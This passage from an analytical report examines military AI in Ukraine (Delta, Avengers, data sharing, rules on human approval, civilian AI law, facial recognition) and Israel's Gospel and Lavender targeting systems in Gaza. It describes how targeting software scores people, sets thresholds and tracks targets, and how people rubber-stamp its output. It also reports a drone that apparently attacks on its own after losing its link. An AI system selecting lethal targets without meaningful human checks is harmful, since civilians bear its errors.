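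Legal review raises the same problem. According to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*, a state may have to review a weapon again after modifying it in the field. If every retraining counted as a modification, lawyers might have to review the same drone every few weeks. Approving the retraining process in advance and requiring each new version to pass fixed tests would be more workable.

### Delta, Avengers and the Defence AI Center

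Delta shows Ukrainian and Russian positions on a live map that soldiers can open on a phone or tablet. One module, Vezha, collects drone video and analyses it with AI. Another, Target Hub, distributes targets among neighbouring units, while Mission Control tracks drone crews, their routes and their tasks. According to Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), Delta also has a map of cultural heritage sites, which planners can check before a strike.

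The Avengers software, which works inside Delta, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras, according to The Cipher Brief. People validate these targets and decide whether to use ammunition on them, so Avengers is a decision-support system. That maximum averages one detection every 50 seconds. The number of analysts is not public. If 50 were on duty at all times, each would receive a detection about every 42 minutes, enough time to examine it properly. With five analysts, each would receive one about every four minutes. These are averages, and detections surely come in bursts during an attack.

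The Cipher Brief warns that tired staff will "rubber-stamp" what the software proposes. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that human-in-the-loop control is an illusion because operators almost always feel pressure to defer to the machine. Hoskins's claim is too sweeping, given the experiment in which participants trusted human intelligence officers more than software. The Cipher Brief proposes auditing how often people overrule the system and treating approval rates near 100 per cent as a warning. Ukraine has published no such figures.

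In March 2026 the defence ministry founded the Defence AI Center, also called A1, with funding from Britain's defence ministry. Its main tasks are to analyse combat data, forecast enemy actions, and develop autonomous systems and new command tools. Its head, Danylo Tsvok, wants a single operating system that recommends decisions at every level from front-line units to strategic command (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). He expects such a system in three to five years.

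Tsvok denies that the aim is to build killer robots. "It's not about reaching 100% autonomy," he told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Newsday (2026). He also told Hunder that AI systems could eventually outpace the people who supervise them. The centre's stated tasks do not include independent testing or legal oversight. It could set good technical standards, but it would be judging systems that it is also supposed to help introduce.

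The centre was a project of Fedorov, who had earlier run the digital ministry. President Zelenskyy dismissed him as defence minister on 15 July after six months in office, according to Livingstone's *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up* (2026). Parliament approved Yevhenii Khmara as his successor on 19 August, as B.T.'s *Ukraine får ny forsvarsminister* (2026) ("Ukraine gets a new defence minister") reported. Khmara was still minister on 23 November, when he addressed NATO parliamentarians, according to Mukhina's *In his first speech at NATO Parliamentary Assembly, Defense Minister Khmara says* (2026).

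### Who gets the battlefield data

Ukraine offers companies labelled images for training recognition software through two platforms. One of them, Brave1 Dataroom, which Ukraine created with the American data-analysis company Palantir, mainly serves developers of systems that detect and intercept aerial targets. Fedorov said in May 2026 that more than 100 companies were using Dataroom to train over 80 models.

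The other platform, Avengers Labs, contains about 5 million labelled frames, mostly from Delta. They show tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, drones and individual infantry soldiers. The ministry announced in August that Ukrainian defence companies had received access. Ukrinform's *Україна і Данія співпрацюватимуть у сфері штучного інтелекту для оборони* (2026) ("Ukraine and Denmark will cooperate on AI for defence") reported that the ministry signed an agreement in November to admit Denmark's defence AI centre, one of the first foreign partners, so data sharing has continued under Khmara.

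Fedorov described the terms as an exchange in which partners train their models on data from a real war and Ukraine gets better weapons sooner. The public accounts leave out who owns a trained model and whether a company may sell it to another army for use in a different war. The main safeguard they describe is that companies using Avengers Labs can train models without direct access to sensitive information, which protects Ukrainian secrets but does not control how anyone later uses the models.

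Every category of data that The Insider lists is military. This matters for safety because software trained only on military examples may label a farm vehicle as the military vehicle it most resembles, so developers also need many pictures of civilians and their vehicles. Avengers Labs may contain such pictures, but the ministry has not advertised them.

Besides hosting data, Palantir supplies software to Ukraine's ministries and armed forces. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, visited Kyiv in June 2022, and the company keeps a small team there to adapt its software to front-line needs. The education ministry uses Palantir software to assess school safety, and the economy ministry uses it to decide which areas to clear of mines first. The armed forces use its MetaConstellation system to combine satellite data for reconnaissance and targeting. Fedorov has said that Palantir systems also help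 analyse and plan long-range strikes inside Russia. He has not confirmed that the army uses Gotham, a Palantir product that can find a target and select a weapon to strike it. Ukraine remains responsible under international law for the strikes its forces carry out, even when they follow a recommendation from a foreign company's software.

### What the rules say about human approval

Accounts of Ukraine's policy on autonomous weapons are inconsistent. A UNITED24 Media article reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception, but also that Ukraine has "no official policy or framework" on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on using AI during the final stage of interception, which, taken literally, would outlaw terminal guidance.

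The text of the ministry's rule is not public, and neither outlet identifies an order by number or date. Both of UNITED24 Media's statements could be true if the ministry has an internal instruction, perhaps only for certain systems, but no general policy. Other evidence also suggests that there is no general policy. CSIS found that the defence ministry had released no public strategy for AI or autonomous systems. The digital ministry, which is responsible for AI regulation and runs Brave1, said in a white paper that it would not propose rules for AI in defence. An analyst told GZERO Media that Ukraine has no regulation limiting military AI because it needs something that works against Russian troops. Human verification is best described as a principle that officials affirm, but whose scope and exceptions are unknown.

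The most detailed public text is the guide from Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. Two legal academics wrote it with two lawyers from the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's military branch for drones, and the defence ministry's legal department advised them. The guide quotes the armed forces' doctrine of January 2024, which defines an unmanned system as equipment that can work autonomously, by remote control or according to a preset plan. The doctrine's definition does not explain what autonomous operation means, so the guide adds a definition close to the usual one for an autonomous weapon.

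The guide does not ban such systems, but its conditions are strict:

- People must keep meaningful control over both the choice of target and the moment of the strike.
- Crews should use autonomous systems only where they know how many civilians are present, can monitor the situation constantly and can intervene.
- Densely populated areas are off limits, except in cases of unavoidable military necessity such as defence against an attack.
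- A system that loses its link must return, switch off or destroy itself.

Few drones Ukraine built to work despite jamming could meet the last condition. The Hornet, an attack drone from Eric Schmidt's company, normally proposes targets to an operator, who confirms one. But The Insider reports that a Hornet that loses contact selects and attacks a target by itself. If this is accurate, the drone does the opposite of what the guide recommends and breaks the ministry's rule as UNITED24 Media describes it. The Insider cites no technical document, and may only mean that the drone continues towards a target its operator has already confirmed.

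MaXon's interceptor is a milder case. Its operator chooses the target at the start and can only cancel afterwards, so a person is in the loop for the selection and on the loop for the rest of the flight. If a rule required verification in the final stage, the operator would have to be watching then, over a working link. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia has begun fitting jammers to its attack drones, and that the newest jet-powered ones fly at 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, fast enough to cover a kilometre in six or seven seconds.

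The guide is not binding, and it only recommends an Article 36 review before an autonomous system enters combat, although the treaty makes the review compulsory. Its launch checklist, however, forbids a launch until the crew has confirmed every point, including that the operator keeps the final decision to attack, but a senior commander can override the checklist.

### Whether feedback from soldiers protects civilians

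A defender of Ukraine's approach could reply that soldiers test weapons more severely than any commission. If a drone loses its target in fog, the crew can tell an engineer the next day, and a product that keeps failing will lose its buyers. Delay also leads to deaths. The Insider reports that Ukraine raised its interception rate for Shaheds from 83 to 91 per cent in the six months of Fedorov's tenure, so 9 in every 100 got through instead of 17. New technology was probably only one of the reasons, but holding back a good interceptor for months of review would have put people in Ukrainian cities at greater risk.

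The reply works for failures that a crew can notice. Some of these also endanger civilians, as when a drone loses control and falls on a Ukrainian village. But a crew that destroys a minivan behind Russian lines may never learn that a family was inside. Ukrainian investigators cannot go there, and survivors have no easy way to complain to Kyiv. The crew will record a hit, and if the video later becomes training data with the label "military vehicle", the next version of the software will learn from the mistake as though it were a success.

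Russian conduct makes such errors harder to detect. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* reports that Russian troops have fought in civilian clothes and used civilian vehicles. A burnt-out car on a front-line road may therefore have been a lawful target, and crews have reason to assume it was. The Hornet's software looks for details such as the black number plates of Russian military vehicles, which should spare some civilian cars.

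Someone has to look for such mistakes to find them. The Geneva Call guide recommends that units check for civilian losses after a strike, compare the result with what they expected, keep statistics and learn from them. It also tells commanders to protect soldiers who report violations. If units did all this, their feedback would cover harm to civilians as well as missed targets, but there are no public figures on how many do.

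Records also determine whether anyone can be held responsible. Under Ukrainian and international law, both the operator and the commander can face prosecution for an unlawful strike. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* points out that responsibility is fairly easy to trace when each drone's operator gives a recorded confirmation, as small Ukrainian teams did early in the war. In a large swarm that can lose many drones and still succeed, a particular strike can't be traced to a single confirmation.

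The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) addresses this problem by proposing to hold commanders responsible for the program they load and the area they mark on a map. Its premise that human approval of every strike is "effectively dead" in Ukraine goes further than the evidence, since a person still seems to choose the target in most strikes. But the proposal would suit swarms better than a rule their operators have no time to follow.

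For now, people stay in control largely because soldiers do not trust the software. The analyst interviewed by GZERO Media heard this from every branch of the military the analyst spoke to, from front-line units to those that plan deep strikes. This distrust protects civilians while the software is unreliable. It will fade as developers use feedback from the front to fix the failures soldiers notice, whether or not the mistakes that harm civilians become rarer.

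## Ukraine's civilian AI rules in wartime

Ukraine's digital ministry, which runs Brave1, also regulates civilian AI. In October 2023, twenty months into the full-scale war, it published a two-stage roadmap. Companies and public bodies would first get voluntary tools for finding and reducing the harm their AI might do. Parliament would then pass a binding law modelled on the European Union's AI Act. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and leaves most others alone.

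The white paper that followed in 2024 leaves out defence, so the plan covers AI safety only in the general, civilian sense.

Before the invasion Ukraine had a short policy document, the Concept for AI Development, which the cabinet approved in December 2020. The ministry's own history of its AI policy mentions no binding law that the war interrupted. Ukraine began regulating civilian AI during the war, which is difficult to reconcile with the simplest version of the claim that war crowds out such regulation.

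### Voluntary tools and unfinished laws

Fourteen technology companies, including Grammarly and SoftServe, have signed a voluntary code of conduct. The ministry has also published ten guides to responsible AI use for groups such as civil servants, lawyers and teachers.

Companies can apply to the regulatory sandbox, a programme in which experts check AI products against rules that will later become binding. Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026) reports 90 applications in a year and 15 completed audits by 23 experts. The ministry wants participation to grow from 20 projects in 2026 to 200 in 2030, or about 45 new projects a year, which is three times the number of audits completed so far.

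Ukraine assesses how AI systems affect people's rights using HUDERIA, a method from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* describes how it works. If a ministry wanted software to flag suspicious benefit claims, its staff would first study where they would use it and whom it could hurt, such as displaced people with incomplete papers. They would then consult those people, lawyers and engineers, and decide on remedies such as an audit or a change to the software. They would repeat the assessment whenever the system or its use changed. The assessment is voluntary, so a developer who expects a bad result can skip it.

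Public services already use AI. About three million people used an AI agent in the state's Diia app to get official extracts and pay fines in the month after the agent launched in May 2026.

The ministry presented a draft national strategy to 2030 at a summit in Kyiv in 2025. Estonian experts helped write it, according to ERR News' *Ukraine unveils national AI strategy developed with Estonian experts*. A revised version went out for public consultation in June 2026. dev.ua's *"AI Factory", 30,000 specialists and 500 times more powerful calculations* reported that the cabinet was preparing to approve it, but no report of approval had appeared by early December.

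| Step | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept for AI Development | December 2020 | Approved by the cabinet; the strategy would replace it |
| Roadmap and white paper | 2023 and 2024 | Published, not binding |
| Code of conduct, sandbox, HUDERIA, ten guides | From 2023 onwards | In use, voluntary |
| Strategy to 2030 | Drafts in 2025 and 2026 | No reported approval |
| AI law | Working group first met in 2026 | Being drafted |

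The working group on the law has more than 100 members from government, parliament and elsewhere. The strategy attracted much less attention. The ministry's report on the June consultation names one participant, an association of telecom operators. The ministry accepted the association's request to list the state's dependence on foreign cloud services among the threats, but refused to add a sentence against state platforms monopolising the market. The report records no comments from human rights groups.

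### Risk and defence in the draft strategy

An earlier English version of the draft, the ministry's *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, explains the reasoning more fully than the June text. The ministry accepts that AI can fail, be misused and disrupt jobs, but it proposes to manage these risks rather than avoid them, warning that "an excessive focus on risk avoidance" could limit the benefits. It also treats failure to deploy AI widely as a strategic risk, because Ukraine could fall behind economically and weaken its defences.

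That position is reasonable on its own, since every government that permits AI accepts some risk, but its value depends on whether anyone has to measure the risks. In the English version, the ministry set a target of formal risk assessments for at least 70 per cent of high-risk systems by 2028 and all of them by 2030. The corresponding table in the June text, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року* ("Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine to 2030"), has only a target for publishing information about the AI systems that public bodies use. The ministry could still require the assessments in the operational plan or the future law, so the change is concerning but doesn't prove a retreat.

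Defence comes first in both versions. The ministry wants the armed forces to build up skills, computing power and ways of handling data, which public services and businesses can later use. By 2030 it wants the army to field an AI system within eight weeks of confirming the need for it, with an interim target of twelve weeks in 2028. The other two defence indicators count projects under way and specialists trained. None of the three indicators covers errors, legal reviews or harm to civilians.

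The June draft includes some military safety measures. The government would set up a working group on ethics and law, teach commanders and operators to use AI ethically, and require a security assessment before state projects that use AI. These measures cover training and procedure but set no standard that a weapon would have to meet. In the more ambitious English version, the ministry hopes to turn Ukraine's wartime experience into rules for autonomous weapons and to become an "architect of global standards". Ukraine is not yet well placed to do that, because it has not published its own rule on human approval of strikes.

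The Cairo Review gives a more favourable account of present practice. It reports that legal experts and ethicists help Brave1 evaluate projects, and that they check compliance with international humanitarian law. If that is correct, some weapons get legal scrutiny that the published testing and approval procedures do not mention. The article does not cite any project that Brave1 changed or rejected for legal reasons.

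The boundary between civilian and military AI is less clear in practice than the white paper's omission of defence suggests. A government resolution, summarised by Digital State UA, makes the digital ministry responsible for both AI policy and using new technology to strengthen defence. The draft strategy encourages companies to sell battle-tested technology on civilian markets, subject to licences and export controls.

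The war may change even the civilian rules. In the June draft, the ministry plans a national system that sorts AI by risk, based on the EU's categories but adapted to martial law, the use of AI in security and defence, and what the state can afford. The draft does not list the adaptations. They could simply exempt the army, as the EU does. But martial law applies to the whole country, so the wording would also let officials put a civilian system, such as one that screens displaced people for aid, in a lower risk category than the EU would.

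### How Europe and the war pull on the timetable

Ukraine wrote EU membership into its constitution as a goal in 2019, and a state that joins must apply EU law, including the AI Act. Ukrainian companies must also follow the Act when they sell AI products in the EU. Ukraine therefore has good reason not to abandon the second stage of its plan. It has less reason to hurry, because most of the obligations become unavoidable only at accession, and nobody knows when that will be.

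The ministry's draft is imprecise about timing. In one passage, the ministry plans to align Ukrainian law with the AI Act between 2027 and 2030. In another, voluntary tools have priority until 2028, when a law and a single digital regulator take over. Work on the bill has nonetheless begun, so the later date may just allow time for drafting and preparation.

The war gives Ukraine a reason to adopt AI quickly. In early 2025 the then prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, promised AI in all key areas of government, with "special emphasis" on AI weapons, according to Ukrinform's *PM: Ukraine aims to be among top three AI leaders by 2030*. In *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє* (2026) ("Our future depends on this"), 24 Канал interviewed Roman Kyslyi, the new head of the digital ministry's AI centre. The broadcaster's summary presented the interview as explaining why Ukraine cannot risk being cautious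 in the AI race, but Kyslyi himself talked mostly about Ukrainian-language models and keeping personal data in the country.

But the war is only part of the reason for the hurry. Only 4.6 per cent of Ukrainian businesses reported using AI in 2025, and the ministry wants 75 per cent to do so by 2030. A peacetime government with the same adoption rate and target might also put off strict rules for fear of discouraging companies.

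The war also slows regulation less deliberately, by using up the people and money that enforcement needs. The ministry lists emigration, unstable electricity and a limited capacity to supervise AI among its main problems. Ukraine also lacks the national technical standards it would need to certify high-risk systems, so even a perfect copy of the AI Act would be hard to enforce at first. In the June draft the ministry asks for money and experts to set up a regulator, which will need inspectors to enforce a law that takes effect in 2028. Yet in its explanatory note to the draft, the ministry states that the strategy needs no additional budget funds. It expects to rely on existing budgets and foreign aid.

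Ukraine's reliance on voluntary tools until 2028 is weak evidence of crowding out, because the economy and a shortage of inspectors would explain much of it. The planned adaptation to martial law is stronger evidence, because officials cite the war as the reason for departing from the EU's categories. The strength of that evidence depends on which civilian systems the adaptation affects.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

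Ukraine has also signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which could bind it before any EU law does. Adopted in May 2024, the convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. States that join must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, keep records that let people contest decisions, and provide remedies when AI violates someone's rights. For private companies, a state can either apply the convention's obligations directly or use other measures that achieve the same purpose.

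The convention treats defence and national security differently. Article 3 excludes national defence altogether, so the treaty does not cover a targeting program or an attack drone. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, but it must still act consistently with international law, including its human rights obligations. This distinction matters in Ukraine, where soldiers, police and the security service may all use the same software. The treaty covers a police force searching for a thief but not an army unit searching for enemy officers, and it could either cover or exclude a checkpoint run jointly by soldiers and police.

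Ukraine signed the convention on 15 May 2025. The digital ministry acknowledged in the explanatory note of June 2026 that parliament still had to ratify it before it could take effect for Ukraine. The English version of the strategy misleadingly lists the convention among international frameworks that Ukraine has already adopted.

Israel is not a member of the Council of Europe, but non-members can join the convention. Israel signed on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened for signature, and had not ratified it by mid-2025. The convention excludes defence, so signing it did not restrict either government's military freedom and is little evidence of how either would respond to limits on weapons.

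Ukraine continues to cooperate with the Council of Europe in other ways. The Council's Action Plan for Ukraine for 2027–2030 is the first to make AI a priority, according to the Ukrainian government's website.

### Facial recognition in war and in daily life

Facial recognition is one wartime tool that can move into civilian use. Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs of faces from websites and social networks without asking the people in them. Its software converts each face into a list of numbers, and photographs of the same person produce similar lists. When an official uploads a new photograph, the software finds those with the most similar lists and returns them with links to the pages they came from. The official then decides whether any of them show the same person.

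Reuters reported in March 2022 that Ukraine's defence ministry had begun to use Clearview's facial recognition service, which the company offered for free. Clearview said its database included more than two billion images from VKontakte, a Russian social network, which made it useful for identifying Russians. Ukrainian officials used it to identify dead soldiers and contacted their families through social media. They later used it to investigate war crimes and to look for Ukrainian children taken to Russia. By November 2023, according to Time magazine, more than 1,500 officials in 18 Ukrainian government agencies, only some of them military, were using it.

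Critics objected from the start. Albert Fox Cahn, who ran a New York group that campaigns against surveillance, warned Reuters that wrong matches at checkpoints or in battle could lead to civilian deaths. Even a fairly accurate system can make many such mistakes when few of the people it checks are enemies. If soldiers scan 10,000 travellers, ten of whom are Russian agents, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 200, it will flag about 50 innocent people. Even if it also catches all ten agents, five out of six people it flags will be innocent. Clearview's chief executive said that a match should never be the only basis for identifying someone, but a frightened soldier at a checkpoint might not follow that advice.

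Privacy International objected to Clearview's business model, arguing that the war helped the company make a disputed product look respectable. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 for how it handled people's photographs.

Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister, defended the messages to Russian families as a courtesy to the soldiers' mothers, who could learn that their sons had died and collect the bodies. The messages could also turn Russians against the war, so kindness was probably not the only motive. His defense does not cover wrong matches or what happens to the tool after the war.

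A bill from the interior ministry has made that last worry more concrete. The Cairo Review reports that the bill would create a national video monitoring system under the ministry's control, which would use facial recognition to identify people in real time and store personal data for up to 15 years. Cameras would record continuously in streets, schools, businesses and clinics. The ministry's stated reason is public safety, a serious argument in a country where Russian agents carry out sabotage, but finding saboteurs does not obviously require keeping schoolchildren's data for 15 years. There is no evidence that the system would use Clearview's software, but officials have grown used to identifying strangers by their faces, and the state could keep doing so after the emergency that justified it ends.

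Copying the EU's AI Act would make a practical difference here. The Act forbids using AI to build or expand face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, which is how Clearview built its database. It also bans police from identifying people by their faces in real time in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing person or responding to a terrorist threat. A faithful Ukrainian version would rule out much of what the interior ministry has proposed, while leaving the army free to keep searching for Russian soldiers. A version adapted to martial law might allow both the ministry's proposals and the army's searches.

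## Israel's AI systems for recommending targets in Gaza

Israel has used software in Gaza to suggest whom and what to attack. The two best-known systems are Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other sites, and Lavender, which rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Even severe critics of the army accept that a person approves the strikes, but how much that person checks first is disputed.

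Most public knowledge of the two systems comes from officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. *'A mass assassination factory'*, published by +972 in November 2023, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), which first described the system of that name, relied on six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. The Guardian also covered their testimony, but +972 had shared the accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so its coverage added no new witnesses.

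A few documents also exist, including slides from a 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and a 2021 book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, about building a "target machine". Human Rights Watch (2024) drew on both, and on data that the army had apparently put online by mistake, but could not establish when and where the army used the systems, or what other information officers combined with them.

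### Gospel and the supply of buildings

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) say in a public paper that Gospel combines data from separate collections and suggests to an analyst which physical objects may have a military connection. The IDF first used it in an operation in 2021. Outsiders know less about how Gospel works than about how Lavender does, but Human Rights Watch thinks both systems probably learn in the same way.

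Officers told +972 Magazine that Gospel recommends, among other things, private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad live. Human Rights Watch, citing media reports, says it also recommends "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings that the army attacks partly to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The army said that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were power targets, and that these attacks damaged Hamas headquarters and other assets. The laws of war have no category of power target, so each building has to qualify as a military objective on its own.

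Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet that Gospel generated 100 new targets a day in 2021, whereas the army had at times produced 50 a year in Gaza. That would be a 730-fold increase, but Kochavi seems to be comparing wartime days with peacetime years, so the true gain is probably smaller.

The army says that an analyst must examine each suggestion independently and that an authorised officer must approve it. The officers described a faster routine. One had worked in the targets division, which the army created in 2019 to speed up this work with AI. He said that staff followed a checklist, had no time to examine a target in depth and felt judged by how many targets they produced. According to five sources, each target's file included a prediction of how many civilians a strike on a home would kill. When the general order was "Collateral Damage 5", officers could attack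 any target with five or fewer predicted civilian deaths.

### How Lavender scores people

Lavender takes in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The officers told Abraham that it gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. The lecture slides show software that works on the same principle. It finds features that known militants share, then rates other people by how closely they match those features. Human Rights Watch believes the lecture describes either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

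Sariel's book gives examples of such features, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. These can all have innocent explanations, especially in a war, when families flee and lend each other phones. The training data is also lopsided, because in the method used, called positive-unlabelled learning, engineers give the software a list of suspected militants but no list of confirmed civilians, only a large population whose status nobody has established. Human Rights Watch says that the process relies largely on guesswork. This criticism is harsh, because users can check a sample of the results against other intelligence, but the scores can be no better than the list of militants the software learned from.

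A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that this list included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. If so, a rescue worker's ordinary pattern of calls could raise the scores of other people with similar jobs. Other officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned.

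The documents and the witnesses agree that a high score leads to a recommendation only once someone sets a threshold. In the lecture, the AI chief said that his unit ranked the results and chose the threshold. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people, according to four of the six sources. Most were suspected junior militants. The army denies that such a list existed.

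The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90 per cent had a connection to Hamas. The only evidence for this check is anonymous testimony. After the check, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

### From a name to a strike

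The officers said that one human check remained for suspected junior militants. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, did dozens a day and confirmed only that the target was male. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. The check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. B. said that most of Lavender's errors came from phones that other men were using.

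Officers then entered names into tracking programs. One of these, "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a targeted man entered his family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. It warned that phone location data alone is too imprecise for targeting strikes.

Another program estimated how many civilians were in the house. In Abraham's account, it reduced the number of pre-war residents by the share of the neighbourhood that seemed to have left. If half had left, a house with ten residents was counted as holding five people. But families tend to leave or stay together, so the house was more likely to hold ten people or none than five, and relatives from elsewhere might have moved in. If the limit was five, a strike on a house holding all ten could go ahead. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing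 that several families were hiding inside.

Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the Israeli army's evacuation website that gives this part of the account some documentary support. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used the data.

Two officers said that in the first weeks the army let them kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each suspected junior militant, whereas it had allowed none in earlier wars. The army accepted more than 100 for some senior commanders. In December 2024, the New York Times gave firmer evidence for the figure of 20. Drawing on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, it reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. The army acknowledged that its rules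 had changed after the attack but said that its forces had followed the law.

An army can lawfully use a numerical limit on expected civilian deaths to decide which strikes need a senior officer's approval. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led campaign against ISIS, said in 2021 that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. But someone must still judge proportionality for each target, and the Israeli officers said that nobody did so for junior militants.

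Three sources said the army saved its more expensive bombs by using only unguided ones on these men, which destroyed whole houses. Hours could pass between the alert and the strike. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had left by 3 a.m., when the air force bombed the building with two other families inside. The army also stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets, so it had no good way to find out whether Lavender was still right 90 per cent of the time.

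The witnesses' accounts are not fully consistent. B. said that the limit in the first week was 15 civilians for each person marked by AI, yet the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists only after about two weeks. Another officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted no more than a week or two. People who served in different units may well remember different things, but the discrepancy makes it hard to estimate how many strikes Lavender led to.

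### The army's answer

The IDF calls it "completely false" that AI systems select targets by themselves or that the army uses them to carry out unlawful strikes. It says a trained analyst identifies each target under a binding procedure of the Intelligence Directorate, which uses the legal definition of a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and a third person, an operational commander, decides whether to strike after considering legal and humanitarian advice. According to the IDF, the procedure requires a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for every strike and forbids approving strikes by category.

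The IDF says that Gospel only directs an analyst's attention to certain objects, and that the analyst must examine the sources behind each suggestion. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says that staff regularly update and verify the data, that the database is not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and that an entry alone can't justify treating someone as a target. The IDF argues that the tools make mistakes less likely because they give analysts easier access to relevant information, and that it needs such tools because Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters and hides them among civilians.

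If soldiers followed this procedure, most of the criticism of Lavender would fail. But the IDF mainly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what happened in operation rooms in the autumn of 2023. Both accounts can be accurate if orders at the time overrode the written procedure or nobody enforced it. Abraham's sources also said that people approved targets with very little checking, which is a weaker claim than the one the IDF rebuts.

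Some earlier official statements fit the officers' account better. In November 2023 the IDF's spokesperson praised Gospel for using automatic tools to "produce targets at a fast pace". The IDF now says that its tools cannot generate targets on their own. This may be only a change of wording, since a suggestion becomes a target once an analyst accepts it. The description of Lavender as a database is harder to reconcile with the lecture on ranking people and choosing a threshold, unless the lecture was about a different tool. The IDF could settle much of this by publishing how many suggestions its analysts rejected and how long they spent on each, but its paper doesn't include these figures.

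The documentary NAZA, whose title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, revived the dispute in 2026. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), write in *‘NAZA’* that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. The film draws on 24 anonymous testimonies, and the army disputed its allegations when the Guardian put it online on 7 December, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026). Zlochin (2026) argues in the Jewish Chronicle article *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* that the directors misrepresent a system meant to minimise casualties, and doubts that the witnesses knew first-hand about the decisions they describe.

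That doubt matters for claims about what senior commanders intended, but much less for B.'s account of his own 20-second checks. However, Abraham gathered testimony for both the Lavender article and the film, so the film adds less independent confirmation than the number of witnesses suggests.

### What a 10 per cent error rate means

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were there wrongly, the system mismarked 3,700 people. That is about one in 600 of Gaza's population of 2.3 million, so a system can make that many mistakes even if it classifies almost every civilian correctly.

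The 10 per cent figure is a rough estimate because it comes from a sample of several hundred people. If the sample had 300 people, the true error rate could easily be between 6.5 and 13.5 per cent, which would mean about 2,400 to 5,000 misidentified people. The reported check also measured whether someone had a connection to Hamas, so a police officer or civil defence worker might count as a correct result even though the law would normally protect them as civilians.

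There is also reason to suspect that the error rate was higher when the list was longest, because lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people listed were militants, Lavender had found 33,300 of them. According to +972 Magazine, Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, so Lavender would have had to identify almost all of them, along with several thousand from Islamic Jihad. That seems unlikely, because B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. More probably, officers were using a broad definition of a militant, or more than 10 per cent of the people on the longest list had been misidentified.

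Multiplying these figures would overstate the death toll. Fifteen civilians for each of 37,000 people would be 555,000, almost a quarter of Gaza's population, whereas Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. The army cannot have struck everyone on the list, and the permitted number of civilian deaths was a maximum that many strikes must have stayed well below.

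Checking each of 37,000 people for twenty seconds takes about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 100 analysts 37 days, at ten hours a day. An hour may still be too short to establish that someone is a militant, but the army's targets division has hundreds of staff, so it could have checked much more thoroughly. One source who defended the practice said that junior militants were not worth the time. Both the division's capacity and this reasoning bear directly on the duty of precaution.

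The law also presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. Human Rights Watch objects that Lavender in effect reverses this presumption by casting suspicion on people for lawful behaviour. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak go further and argue in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. If the officers' account is accurate, the case for a violation is strong. But it depends on how the army used the scores, because an analyst could lawfully use the same software to choose which file to open first.

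### Automation bias or an order to trust the machine

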